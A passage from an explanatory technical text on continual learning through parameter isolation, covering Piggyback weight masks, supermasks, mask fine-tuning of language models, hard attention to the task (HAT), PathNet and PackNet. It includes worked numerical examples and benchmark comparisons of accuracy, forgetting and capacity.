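A unit with four weights, 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1, shows how this works. Scores start at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.005, so all four weights are active at first and the network behaves like the original backbone. Suppose that every input is 1, which makes the output 1.5, and that raising the output would lower the error, with $\partial E/\partial y = -1$. One training step of size 0.02 then has the following effect:

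| Weight | Score before | Gradient | Score after | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0.012 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.028 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.030 | 1 |

The weight of −0.5 was lowering the output. Once its score falls below the threshold, the mask switches it off and the output rises to 2. The weight can be switched back on later because the gradient formula does not contain the mask value, so its score still receives updates. Four weights allow 16 different masks, and millions of weights allow far more, so a fixed backbone can still produce many different filters.

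In this formula, the gradient is proportional to the size of the weight. Typical weight sizes differ from layer to layer, so scores in some layers would change much faster than in others. Mallya and colleagues dealt with this by using Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam and the constant starting score together raised accuracy by about two percentage points over the alternatives they tried.

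Once training ends, the method discards the scores and keeps only the mask. The mask takes one bit per weight, and an ordinary weight takes 32 bits, so each new task adds about 3% to the size of the network.

### How well masks worked

In Piggyback, one task's mask doesn't reduce the weights available to another, so task order makes no difference. Mallya and colleagues compared it with PackNet on VGG-16, using the same three small datasets plus paintings (which the network had to match to their artists) and hand-drawn sketches. They trained PackNet on the tasks in two orders, from birds to sketches and from sketches to birds. The table gives percentage errors, with the tasks in the first order.

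| Task | PackNet, birds first | PackNet, sketches first | Piggyback | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 22.30 | 29.69 | 20.99 | 21.30 |
| Cars | 15.81 | 21.66 | 11.87 | 12.49 |
| Flowers | 10.33 | 10.25 | 7.19 | 7.35 |
| Paintings | 32.80 | 31.48 | 29.91 | 29.84 |
| Sketches | 28.62 | 24.88 | 22.70 | 23.54 |

Piggyback matched or slightly beat separate networks on every task except paintings, where it did slightly worse. Mallya and colleagues suggest that training only the masks prevents some overfitting. ImageNet error stayed at 28.42% because Piggyback never prunes the backbone. The separate networks had a lower error on cars in this paper (12.49%) than in the PackNet paper (13.97%), so results from the two papers are not directly comparable. Piggyback's masks needed somewhat more storage than PackNet's nested ones, bringing the total to 621 MB, compared with 587 MB for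 PackNet and 3,222 MB for six separate networks.

Piggyback had higher error than a separate network on deeper and more compact architectures. On cars, its error was 10.38% against 8.17% with ResNet-50, and 10.87% against 8.64% with DenseNet-121. The gap was widest on paintings, which look least like ImageNet's photographs. It was 4.3 percentage points with ResNet-50 and 6.0 with DenseNet-121.

Part of this gap came from batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations. Switching off weights changes the typical size of the activations, but the rescaling still used values from ImageNet. When Mallya and colleagues trained new values for the painting task, error fell from 28.67% to 25.92% on ResNet-50 and from 29.56% to 25.90% on DenseNet-121. Separate networks still had lower error, at 24.40% and 23.59%.

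Piggyback also did well in the Visual Decathlon, a public challenge with ten varied image tasks. It scored 2,838 points using nine masks on one backbone, which took 1.28 times the storage of a single network. Fine-tuning a separate network for each task scored 2,500 and took ten times the storage of a single network. The best competitor in the comparison scored 2,851 and took 2.17 times.

### What the backbone contributes

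Piggyback masks switch off surprisingly few of the shared weights, so a task's mask holds only part of what the network uses to perform it. On VGG-16, the flower mask removed 4.5% of the weights, the car mask 17.0% and the painting mask 34.1%. In general, the tasks that the original ImageNet features handled worst needed the most changes. Most of the changes were in the middle and later layers, and bird and flower classification used the early layers almost unchanged.

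The flower and car masks together remove at most 21.5% of the weights, so the two tasks share at least 78.5% of the network. Unlike PackNet, Piggyback assigns no weights to cars, and only the pattern of zeros is specific to that task.

To find out how much the backbone matters, Mallya and colleagues trained masks on three versions of ResNet-50. One had learned ImageNet, and another had learned Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes such as beaches and bedrooms. The third had random weights and no training at all. The percentage errors were:

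| Task | ImageNet backbone | Places365 backbone | Random backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 18.41 | 28.50 | 66.24 |
| Cars | 10.38 | 13.70 | 77.79 |
| Flowers | 5.23 | 10.92 | 71.17 |
| Paintings | 28.67 | 31.24 | 64.74 |
| Sketches | 20.09 | 23.17 | 43.75 |

The ImageNet backbone worked best for every task, even though Places365 has more images. ImageNet covers animals, plants, vehicles and many other objects, so a network trained on it probably learns a wider range of useful features. The advantage was especially large for birds and flowers.

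Random guessing among 196 types of car would be wrong about 99.5% of the time, so the 77.79% error on the random backbone shows that a mask can hold some knowledge by itself. But the drop from 77.79% to 10.38% came from what the backbone had already learned about other images. A car mask mostly selects from that knowledge, and deleting the mask would leave all of it in place. Each added task depends on the backbone but not on the other added tasks.

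### Masks over a random network

A random backbone contains no learned knowledge that could survive the deletion of a mask, so better results on random weights would make a task much easier to remove. Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, pursued this idea, though their aim was to learn thousands of tasks without forgetting. Earlier research had found that a large random network contains subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights. A mask that picks out such a subnetwork is called a supermask. Wortsman and colleagues learn one supermask $M_i$ for each task $i$ and compute

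$$p = f(x,\; W \odot M_i)$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $W$ never changes from its random starting values. Within each layer, every weight is either $+c$ or $-c$, with the sign chosen at random. A computer can regenerate all of them from one short random seed, so the system needs to store little besides the masks.

In the main image experiments, each weight again has a score, but the method keeps a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring weights in each layer instead of using a threshold. Wortsman and colleagues split ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each and gave the network the task label. Average accuracy was 89.58%, compared with 92.55% for a separately trained network per task. The supermasks needed about 195 MB and the separate networks about 10,200 MB.

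These accuracies are far higher than Piggyback's on a random backbone, but the tasks were much easier. They involved choosing among ten classes rather than 196 types of car, and ImageNet has many more training images per class. Wortsman and colleagues also chose the random weights and the fraction of active weights to suit masking.

They also split CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes each. Supermasks reached 89.57% accuracy and separate networks 91.62%. Starting the scores for each new mask from the average of all earlier masks raised supermask accuracy to 91.66% and made training faster. *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning* (2022) points out that tasks cannot share learned knowledge through weights that never change. Starting from the average lets them share it through the masks instead.

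When masks are trained independently, deleting one task's mask erases what the network learned from that task without affecting any other task. If later masks started from an average that included the deleted mask, they would still work after the deletion, but they would retain some influence from the deleted task. The deletion would then not be exact unlearning, which requires the remaining model to be indistinguishable from one that never trained on the deleted data.

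Separate masks also gave Wortsman and colleagues a way to do without the task label. They blend all $k$ masks in equal proportions and run the input through the blended network:

$$p(\alpha) = f\Big(x,\; W \odot \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i M_i\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}$$

The right mask should produce a confident answer, meaning class probabilities with low entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread). The method calculates how the entropy would change if each $\alpha_i$ grew slightly, then selects the mask that would reduce it fastest. This needs only one gradient calculation, however many masks there are.

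They tested this on 2,500 versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The network had to identify both the version and the digit from a single image, which meant choosing among 25,000 labels. After learning all 2,500 tasks, it was right 93.45% of the time, compared with 94.71% for separate networks. Scrambled digits are an unusually favourable case because the tasks are equally hard and have little in common. Wortsman and colleagues found that on harder, more varied tasks, mask selection fails when a wrong mask gives a confident answer.

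The number of masks still grows with the number of tasks. To avoid this, Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network, which holds many patterns as stable states of one fixed set of connections. The method averaged 97.43% accuracy on MNIST digits split into five tasks, but it put all the masks into the same matrix, so nobody could remove a task by deleting its file.

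### Masks in language models

Piggyback's idea has recently worked in much larger models. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted language models by setting some weights to zero and changing nothing else. They masked only the gate projection, a weight matrix in each block that controls how much signal passes through the block's intermediate channels. They replaced Piggyback's hard threshold with a smooth curve from 0 to 1 that steepens during training until it is practically a step.

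Masking raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 60.27% to 83.55%, while training all of its weights gave 83.24%. The mask deleted fewer than 0.05% of the weights and took up 8.4 MB, compared with about 30,600 MB for a full copy of the fine-tuned model. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, masking reached only 54.44%, against 60.50% for full fine-tuning. Piggyback had also lagged furthest behind on the smaller networks. A larger backbone may give a mask more to select from.

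With the mask in use, accuracy on previous tasks also stayed near its original level, while the other methods lost up to 5.4 percentage points. Removing the mask restores the original model exactly.

Masks can even improve a fully fine-tuned model. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) learned which weights to remove from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, which raised its score on an instruction-following test from 59.6 to 65.6. The choice of weights mattered, since removing weights at random lowered the score to 58.8.

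These results complicate the use of masks for removing knowledge. A deletion mask adds no new values, so the Llama model solved the extra maths problems with weights it already had. Much of the ability must have been nearly present in the backbone. Deleting the mask would remove the improvement but not the weights that made it possible, and someone with suitable training data could learn another mask.

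In *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took an approach closer to PackNet's, training different weights on different kinds of material. They sorted instructions into six categories of thinking, such as memory, analysis and creation, and found the set of weights with the largest average gradients for each category. Any two sets had less than 0.002% of their weights in common. During training, each instruction could update only the weights in its own category's set.

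Jiang and colleagues warn against treating such a small overlap as proof that the sets work independently. The masks control only which weights an instruction can update, and every answer still uses the whole model. The gradients also came from asking the model to name an instruction's category, and the weights that matter most for recognising a request for analysis may not be the ones that carry out the analysis.

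## How does hard attention to the task learn which units each task uses?

Hard attention to the task (HAT) masks a network's units instead of its weights. It learns how many units a task needs, and which ones, while it trains the weights, whereas PackNet fixes in advance what share of the free weights each task keeps.

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) introduced hard attention to the task (HAT) in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*. Their example is a network that learns to tell birds from dogs, and then has to tell brown animals from black ones in the same photographs. Since the images don't change, only the task label indicates which features matter. Most continual learners use the label just to pick an output layer, but HAT uses it to switch units on and off in every layer.

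### A gate on every unit

For each task $t$ and each unit $i$, HAT trains one extra number, $e_{t,i}$, called an embedding. The embedding sets a gate between 0 and 1:

$$a_{t,i} = \sigma(s\, e_{t,i}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-x)}$$

The network multiplies each unit's output by its gate, so a gate of 0 turns the unit off and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. In a convolutional layer, a whole filter counts as one unit. The output layer has no learned gates because each task has its own head.

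Like Piggyback, HAT needs a gradient to train a mask of zeros and ones. Instead of a hard threshold, it starts with a soft gate and hardens it by raising the scale $s$. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), the scale rises in a straight line from almost nothing to a maximum, $s_{\max}$:

$$s = \frac{1}{s_{\max}} + \left(s_{\max} - \frac{1}{s_{\max}}\right)\frac{b-1}{B-1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of the current batch of examples and $B$ is the number of batches in the epoch. With $s_{\max} = 400$, the usual setting, two units with embeddings of 0.02 and −0.02 have these gates:

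| Point in the epoch | Scale $s$ | Gate for 0.02 | Gate for −0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0025 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2.5% of the way | 10 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| A quarter of the way | 100 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| End | 400 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

All units are about equally active at the start of an epoch, and by the end nearly every unit is either on or off. This repeats each epoch. When the network is in use, the scale stays at its maximum.

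At first the embeddings barely moved during training. A steep gate is almost flat except very close to zero, so most embeddings received next to no gradient. Serrà and colleagues corrected this by dividing out the slope of the steep gate and putting in the slope of an ordinary sigmoid, multiplied by $s_{\max}$. If $q$ is the original gradient for an embedding $e$, the corrected one is

$$q' = \frac{s_{\max}\,\sigma(e)\,[1-\sigma(e)]}{s\,\sigma(se)\,[1-\sigma(se)]}\; q$$

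They had also tried training the embeddings 10 to 50 times faster than the weights. That worked almost as well but added another setting to tune.

The embeddings' starting values can cause trouble too. The original method draws them at random, so some gates start to close before the weights have learned anything. Duan (2023), in *HAT-CL*, a software library that reimplements the method, points out that a useful unit may begin with weights of the wrong sign. Training then closes the unit's gate before correcting the weights, and small networks have fewer spare units to replace it. Duan started every embedding at 1 and moved the scale from high to low and back within each epoch, so that the weights settle before the gates do. In a toy problem with five input features, three of them useful, this cut the average time to find the right mask from 338.5 batches to 25.

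### Which weights a later task may change

After each task, HAT updates a record of the units that any task so far has used. Write $u_{t,i}$ for unit $i$'s entry after task $t$:

$$u_{t,i} = \max(a_{t,i},\; u_{t-1,i}), \qquad u_{0,i} = 0$$

Taking the maximum means that once a unit is in use, it stays marked. While the network learns task $t+1$, HAT shrinks the gradient $g_{ij}$ of the weight that runs from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer:

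$$g'_{ij} = \big[1 - \min(u_{t,i},\; u_{t,j})\big]\, g_{ij}$$

HAT freezes a weight only when earlier tasks have used the units at both of its ends, because otherwise the minimum is below 1.

For example, a layer might have two input units, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two output units, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with task 1 using $x_1$ and $y_1$.

| Weight | Value after task 1 | Entry for input unit | Entry for output unit | Share of gradient let through |
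|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to y_1$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 (frozen) |
| $x_1 \to y_2$ | −0.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2 \to y_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 \to y_2$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight $x_2 \to y_1$ looks like a mistake, because it feeds a unit that task 1 needs and yet task 2 may change it. Suppose that an image from task 1 gives $x_1$ an activation of 2 and $x_2$ an activation of 1. Task 1's mask multiplies the second activation by 0, so $y_1$ receives

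$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1.6$$

Now let training on task 2 move the weight from 0.5 to −3. With task 1's mask on, $y_1$ receives

$$0.8 \times 2 + (-3) \times 0 = 1.6$$

and task 1 is unaffected. Without the mask, the input to $y_1$ would have fallen from 2.1 to −1.4, which the network turns into an output of zero. HAT's protection therefore depends on applying the right mask, and so on having the right task label. The weight $x_1 \to y_2$ is free to change for a similar reason: task 1's mask silences $y_2$, whatever reaches it. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) gives the general version, that units with a gate of zero can change freely without affecting the masked output.

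The argument also holds only if $x_1$ keeps its activation of 2. The same rule ensures this when applied to each layer below, down to the image. Serrà and colleagues put no gates on the pixels, so every task sees every pixel, and a weight in the first layer has to freeze as soon as any task uses the unit it feeds. A unit's bias also has to freeze as soon as any task uses that unit.

Other parts of the training procedure can still change what HAT is meant to protect. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, train HAT without weight decay because the two are incompatible. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so it would keep changing weights whose gradients HAT had blocked. Duan's library gives each task its own normalisation layers, which are not meant to be shared.

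Even then, a weight is fully protected only if the gates of both units it connects equal 1. An embedding of 0.01 gives a gate of 0.982 at the maximum scale, so a weight between two such units still gets 1.8% of its gradient. PackNet blocks the gradient to protected weights completely. Serrà and colleagues tried schedules in which the scale becomes infinite, which makes the masks binary and rules out forgetting, but these performed worse. The effect of the remaining gradient can be very small in practice, since De Lange and colleagues measured no forgetting for HAT on Tiny ImageNet.

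Because the method records which units are used, it also freezes some weights that no task needs. Suppose task 2 uses $x_2$ and $y_2$. All four units are now in use, so all four weights between them freeze. But task 1 uses only the weight $x_1 \to y_1$ and task 2 only $x_2 \to y_2$, so the two crossing weights can no longer be trained even though neither task uses them. If eight tasks each took a separate eighth of the units in two neighbouring layers, together they would use one eighth of the weights between those layers and freeze all of them.

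*Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) criticises HAT for using up capacity, arguing that masking a unit also masks every weight that feeds it. HAT's published rule is less strict than this above the first layer, but it can have much the same effect over several tasks.

PackNet avoids this waste by recording an owner for every weight, but its records are much larger than HAT's. The network in the main HAT experiments has 4,544 gated units and about 7.1 million parameters, so a unit mask needs roughly 1,500 times fewer entries than a weight mask. *Ternary Feature Masks* (Masana, Tuytelaars and van de Weijer, 2020), which also masks units, reports a similar saving of more than three orders of magnitude for most networks.

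### Why reusing a unit costs nothing

Without some pressure to economise, the first task could claim the whole network. HAT therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary loss $L$ while it learns task $t$:

$$L' = L + c\,R, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_i a_{t,i}\,(1 - u_{t-1,i})}{\sum_i (1 - u_{t-1,i})}$$

The sums run over all gated units. $R$ is the share of the still-unused units that the new task switches on, and $c$ sets the weight on $R$. A unit that an earlier task uses has $u_{t-1,i} = 1$, so it drops out of both sums.

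In the small layer, $x_2$ and $y_2$ are unused after task 1. If task 2 uses only $x_1$ and $y_1$, the penalty $R$ is 0. If it also uses $x_2$, $R$ is 1/2. If it uses only $x_2$ and $y_2$, $R$ is 1, the highest possible value. Serrà and colleagues also tried a plain penalty that counted every active unit, old or new, and got slightly worse results.

Unlike a PackNet task, a later HAT task can close the gates on old units that interfere with it. But using an old unit incurs a smaller penalty than using a new one, so training favours making the later task depend on old units wherever their features are good enough. This saves capacity, but such dependence is undesirable if the earlier task might have to be deleted.

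### PathNet, an earlier way to learn routes

HAT resembles *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017), an earlier method that searches for a path through a network by trial and error. PathNet divides each layer into modules, which are small blocks of units. A path may use only a few modules per layer, typically three or four at most, and each task has its own final layer.

PathNet begins its search with a set of random paths, 64 in most of the experiments. In the simplest version, it picks two paths, trains each briefly and compares their results. A copy of the winner, with a few random changes, replaces the loser. Over many rounds, the paths converge on one path. PathNet then freezes the modules on that path, resets all the other parameters to random values and starts a new search for the next task. The new paths may include frozen modules, but training on the new task cannot change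 them.

On pairs of noisy digit-recognition tasks, learning the second task took 167 rounds on average, compared with 195 from scratch and 229 with fine-tuning. Fernando and colleagues found no correlation between this speed-up and how much the two tasks' paths overlapped, so reuse alone does not explain it. In their Atari experiments, the first game's path stayed active while the network learned and played the second, so the second game depended on the first by design.

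PathNet's designer has to choose the size of the modules and the maximum number each task can use. HAT works with single units, sets no maximum, and learns which units each task uses by gradient descent, along with the weights.

### Eight datasets in random order

For their main experiment, Serrà and colleagues used eight image datasets as eight tasks. The datasets show digits, letters, house numbers, clothing, traffic signs, faces and everyday objects (two sets), and each has between 10 and 100 classes. The researchers ran each method ten times, with a different random order of tasks each time. All methods used the same basic network, with three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and a matched total of 7.1 million parameters.

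Raw accuracies are hard to average over such different tasks, so they introduced a score called the forgetting ratio. For one task, it is

$$\rho = \frac{A - A_R}{A_J - A_R} - 1$$

where $A$ is the method's accuracy on that task after the latest round of learning, $A_R$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_J$ is the accuracy of a network trained jointly on all the tasks so far. A score of 0 matches joint training and a score of −1 is no better than guessing. The reported figure is the average over all tasks learned so far.

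The name is misleading. Take a task where guessing gives 10% and joint training 90%. A method that ends with 82% scores

$$\frac{82 - 10}{90 - 10} - 1 = -0.10$$

A method gets the same score whether it reaches 90% accuracy and then forgets enough to fall to 82%, or never gets above 82% and forgets nothing. Even a method that cannot forget will therefore score below zero if it learns new tasks badly.

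| Method | After 1 task | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Progressive network | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| PathNet | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| Training only the output layer after task 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.44 |
| Ordinary training | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

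The progressive network already scores −0.10 after one task, when there is nothing to forget, and scores almost the same after eight. Its eight columns and their lateral connections had to fit into 7.1 million parameters, so each column was small and learned less well than a full network. PathNet learned the first task nearly as well as joint training but had increasing difficulty with later ones. Serrà and colleagues attribute both patterns to deciding in advance how much of the network each task gets.

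HAT scored −0.06 against the progressive network's −0.11 because it learned the tasks better within the same number of parameters. The HAT paper describes the gap as a 45% reduction in forgetting, but a progressive network forgets nothing, so HAT cannot have forgotten less. The result is good evidence for letting each task use as much of a fixed network as it needs, but little evidence of how progressive networks perform when they are free to grow.

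PathNet's position in the table is uncertain. Its final score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across the ten runs, which is larger than the score itself. The standard deviation was 0.01 for both HAT and the progressive network, and 0.03 for elastic weight consolidation. The experimenters chose each method's settings using a single order of tasks, and PathNet's settings may not have suited the other orders.

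A second experiment split the everyday-object datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. HAT scored −0.09, elastic weight consolidation −0.18, the progressive network −0.21 and PathNet −0.35. Elastic weight consolidation scored higher than the progressive network and PathNet even though it forgets and they can't. With a small fixed network, running short of capacity can evidently hurt performance more than moderate forgetting does.

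HAT also averaged 98.6% accuracy on ten versions of the MNIST digits, each with its pixels scrambled differently, using 5.8 million parameters. The best earlier result that Serrà and colleagues found was 97.1%, from a penalty method called synaptic intelligence. They treated this test as less important because most pixels in the digit images are blank, which makes it easy to find the few weights that matter for one scrambling and freeze them without interfering with the next.

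None of these comparisons includes PackNet, which appeared while HAT was still in development and later beat HAT in De Lange and colleagues' test.

### Two settings and a capacity gauge

HAT has two main settings. The maximum scale, $s_{\max}$, controls stability. A low value leaves the gates soft, so the network adapts easily but can forget, while a very high value protects old tasks but may make new ones harder to learn. If the penalty constant, $c$, is low, one task may take up nearly the whole network. If it is high, each task has to fit into few units and may lose accuracy. Serrà and colleagues got reasonable results with $s_{\max}$ from 25 to 800 and $c$ from 0.1 to 2.5, though they tested these ranges on only one order of tasks. Their defaults were $s_{\max} = 400$ and $c = 0.75$.

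To see how few weights each task could use, HAT was trained on each dataset separately with $c$ increased to 1.5. The MNIST digits needed only 1.2% of the network's weights, and accuracy barely changed (99.4%, compared with 99.5% for the full network). CIFAR-100 needed 21.4% of the weights, and accuracy still fell from 52.7% to 49.1%.

The masks also show how much of the network is still free. A weight is frozen when both of its units are in use, so one can count the frozen weights in each layer after every task. If half the units in two neighbouring layers are in use, a quarter of the weights between them are frozen, rising to 81% when 90% of the units are in use. Capacity therefore shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. On a much smaller network, Wang and colleagues saw HAT's average accuracy begin to drop sharply around the eighth of 50 tasks, when the network had almost no free weights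 left.

Comparing the masks of two tasks shows how many weights they share. Serrà and colleagues did this for one sequence of tasks, beginning with faces, digits and CIFAR-100, and calculated what percentage of each task's weights every later task reused. In the small layer, task 1's only weight is $x_1 \to y_1$, so a second task that used $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y_1$ would reuse 100% of task 1's weights, while one that used $x_2$ and $y_2$ would reuse none.

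These percentages don't show how much a later task relies on what it reuses. An open gate lets a unit's output through, but that output may matter a great deal to the later task or hardly at all. Duan's library deletes a task cautiously, erasing only the parameters that no other task uses.

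## How well did isolation hold up over many tasks and without task labels?

Isolation can protect every old task perfectly and still produce a poor network. A task that the network learned badly stays badly learned, later tasks may have too few free parameters, and a mask helps only if the user knows which one to apply. Evaluations therefore need to measure the accuracy kept on old tasks separately from the performance of the whole system.

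### A comparison without the old data

De Lange and colleagues tested eleven continual learning methods on three sets of tasks. Tiny ImageNet was split into ten equal tasks with 8,000 training images each. iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, was split into ten tasks of very unequal size, from 5 classes of fungi to 314 classes of birds. RecogSeq was a sequence of eight unrelated datasets: flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers. For Tiny ImageNet, they trained a network of about 3.5 million parameters from scratch. For the other two, they used AlexNet, an image classifier with 57 million parameters that had already been trained on ImageNet.

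Most of the methods have a setting that trades old tasks against new ones, such as the strength of a penalty or PackNet's pruning rate. Researchers had often chosen these settings with validation data from all the tasks, which a real continual learner would not have. De Lange and colleagues used only the current task's data:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the new task, ignoring the old ones, and record the best accuracy it reaches.
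2. Train the real network with the method set to forget as little as possible.
3. If its accuracy on the new task is less than 80% of the copy's, relax the setting and train again.

If the copy reaches 50%, for example, the method has to reach 40%. The table shows some of the results on Tiny ImageNet. Forgetting is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, since the network first learned each task.

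| Method | Family | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Isolation | 49.13% | 0.00 |
| iCaRL | Replay | 47.27% | −1.11 |
| Memory aware synapses | Penalty | 46.90% | 1.58 |
| GEM | Replay | 45.13% | 4.96 |
| Hard attention to the task (HAT) | Isolation | 43.57% | 0.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty | 42.43% | 7.51 |
| Synaptic intelligence | Penalty | 33.93% | 15.77 |
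| Ordinary training | None | 21.30% | 26.90 |
| Joint training on all tasks | None | 55.70% | n/a |

HAT forgot nothing but scored lower than three methods from the other families, two of which did forget. The third, iCaRL, which stores old images and classifies new ones by their similarity to each class's average, improved slightly on old tasks. HAT did better than PackNet on the first task but worse on later ones.

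PackNet's lead over iCaRL is too small to mean much. The same paper reports 47.67% for PackNet on what appears to be the same setup, and iCaRL reached 48.76% with twice as many stored images. PackNet's lead was clearer with dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Its accuracy rose to 54.28%, compared with 48.98% for memory aware synapses and 48.42% for iCaRL. HAT's accuracy fell to 38.11% with dropout, probably because random silencing interferes with its masks.

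De Lange and colleagues concluded that task order made little difference overall. For PackNet on this network, though, accuracy was 50.57% when tasks ran from easy to hard and 43.17% when they ran from hard to easy. This result counts against Mallya and Lazebnik's advice to add the hardest task first.

The gap between PackNet and the penalty methods was larger on the less uniform tasks. On iNaturalist, PackNet's best result was 60.61%, close to the 63.90% of joint training, and the best penalty method reached 55.61%. On RecogSeq, PackNet reached 64.88% and memory aware synapses 45.72%. Freezing protects an old task even when the next one is very different, but penalties worked much less well in that case. Some of the gap comes from tuning, since with the lower learning rates of earlier studies, the penalty methods forgot less on RecogSeq and PackNet was less accurate. Replay methods were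 left out of both tests because they had no rule for dividing their memory among such unequal tasks.

HAT was missing too, because it ran out of free capacity almost at once. Only 4.6% of AlexNet's capacity was free after the first RecogSeq task, and 15.0% after the first iNaturalist task. De Lange and colleagues tried raising the penalty on using new units. On RecogSeq, this never freed much more than 30% of the network. On iNaturalist, it could free over 90%, but accuracy on that first task then fell from about 41% to 23%. They also tried softening the gates to release units from old tasks, but the gates were so close to 0 or 1 that this tended to release either nothing or nearly everything, and in the latter case the network forgot its old tasks.

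The shortage was worst in the early layers, whose features every task needs. PackNet avoids the problem by giving each task the same fraction of every layer's free weights. HAT leaves the division to training, so early tasks can take too much. Even on the ten tasks of Tiny ImageNet, the first two took over 80% of the first layer in a deeper network, and HAT's average accuracy was 8.06%, compared with 5% for guessing.

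### What the theory guarantees

PackNet's zero in the forgetting column follows from its design, but other methods that researchers group under isolation have a weaker basis. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, looked for a condition that covers the whole family. They define the forgetting of an old task $o$ as the rise in its loss since the network learned it:

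$$E_o(\theta) = L_o(\theta) - L_o(\theta_o)$$

Here $\theta_o$ is the list of weights at the end of training on task $o$. They then make two assumptions. Training on each task ends very near a minimum of that task's loss, and the solutions for all the tasks lie close together. Near a minimum, the loss is roughly a bowl, and its shape is given by the Hessian $H_o$, a table of second derivatives that shows how steeply the loss curves in each direction. If $\Delta$ is the change in the weights caused by learning a new task, the network forgets nothing exactly when

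$$\Delta^\top \Big(\sum_o H_o\Big)\, \Delta = 0$$

In words, the weights may move only in directions in which every old task's loss is flat.

Suppose an old task has the loss $(w_1 - 1)^2$ and training has set $w_1$ to 1. Changing a second weight, $w_2$, by 5 causes no forgetting because the loss doesn't depend on $w_2$, while changing $w_1$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove guarantees for two methods that reserve directions instead of individual weights. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients from old tasks and allows only updates at right angles to them. Gradient projection memory does something similar with the activations of each layer. For PackNet and progressive networks, they only sketch a proof informally, arguing that the frozen weights don't move and the weights that do move don't affect the old losses, so the product above is zero.

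These last two methods barely depend on the assumptions, because an old task runs without any of the later weights. Methods that reserve directions lack this protection. On five tasks made by rotating the MNIST digits, orthogonal gradient descent forgot about as much as ordinary training at a learning rate of 0.01, because the solutions ended up far apart. At a rate of 0.00001, the solutions stayed close and it forgot little. Gradient projection memory did well at both rates. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the two assumptions, but it requires a particular kind of unit and a Hessian with no interactions between layers.

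A network that never changes also meets the condition, because its $\Delta$ is 0. Wang and colleagues included a baseline network that learned the first of 20 scrambled versions of MNIST and was then left unchanged. It forgot nothing, but its average accuracy was 14.73%.

### When the free weights run out

An isolation method approaches that extreme as its capacity runs out. To see how soon this matters, De Lange and colleagues split Tiny ImageNet into 40 tasks of five classes each. They then added a very different task, reading digits in photographs of house numbers.

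| Method | Average on 40 tasks | Accuracy on house numbers | Average on all 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | 67.52% | 26.62% | 66.52% |
| iCaRL | 67.10% | 82.27% | 61.88% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 64.03% | 88.54% | 61.19% |
| HAT | 63.30% | 81.40% | 63.71% |
| Memory aware synapses | 60.43% | 88.41% | 35.91% |
| Ordinary training | 24.15% | 93.68% | 22.38% |
| Joint training | 79.40% | 92.76% | 76.71% |

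PackNet gave each task 27.1% of the weights that were still free. That leaves about 3% of the network free after 11 tasks and about three weights in a million after 40, or roughly a dozen in a network of this size. PackNet still had the highest average of the continual learners. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the 40 tasks were similar enough for late ones to run on weights frozen for earlier ones. If so, the last tasks added almost no weights except their output layers, and nearly all the knowledge they use is in weights frozen for other tasks.

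The house-number task required features that the frozen weights didn't supply. PackNet reached 26.62% on it, where guessing would give 10%, though its old tasks were unaffected. Its average over all 41 tasks was still the best of any continual learner because it failed on only one of them. Memory aware synapses learned the new task well but lost nearly 25 points on its average. HAT learned the new task and retained the old ones fairly well. Its early layers were full, but it could reuse their features, and it had 18.8% of its capacity left in a later layer.

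### Letting protected weights move

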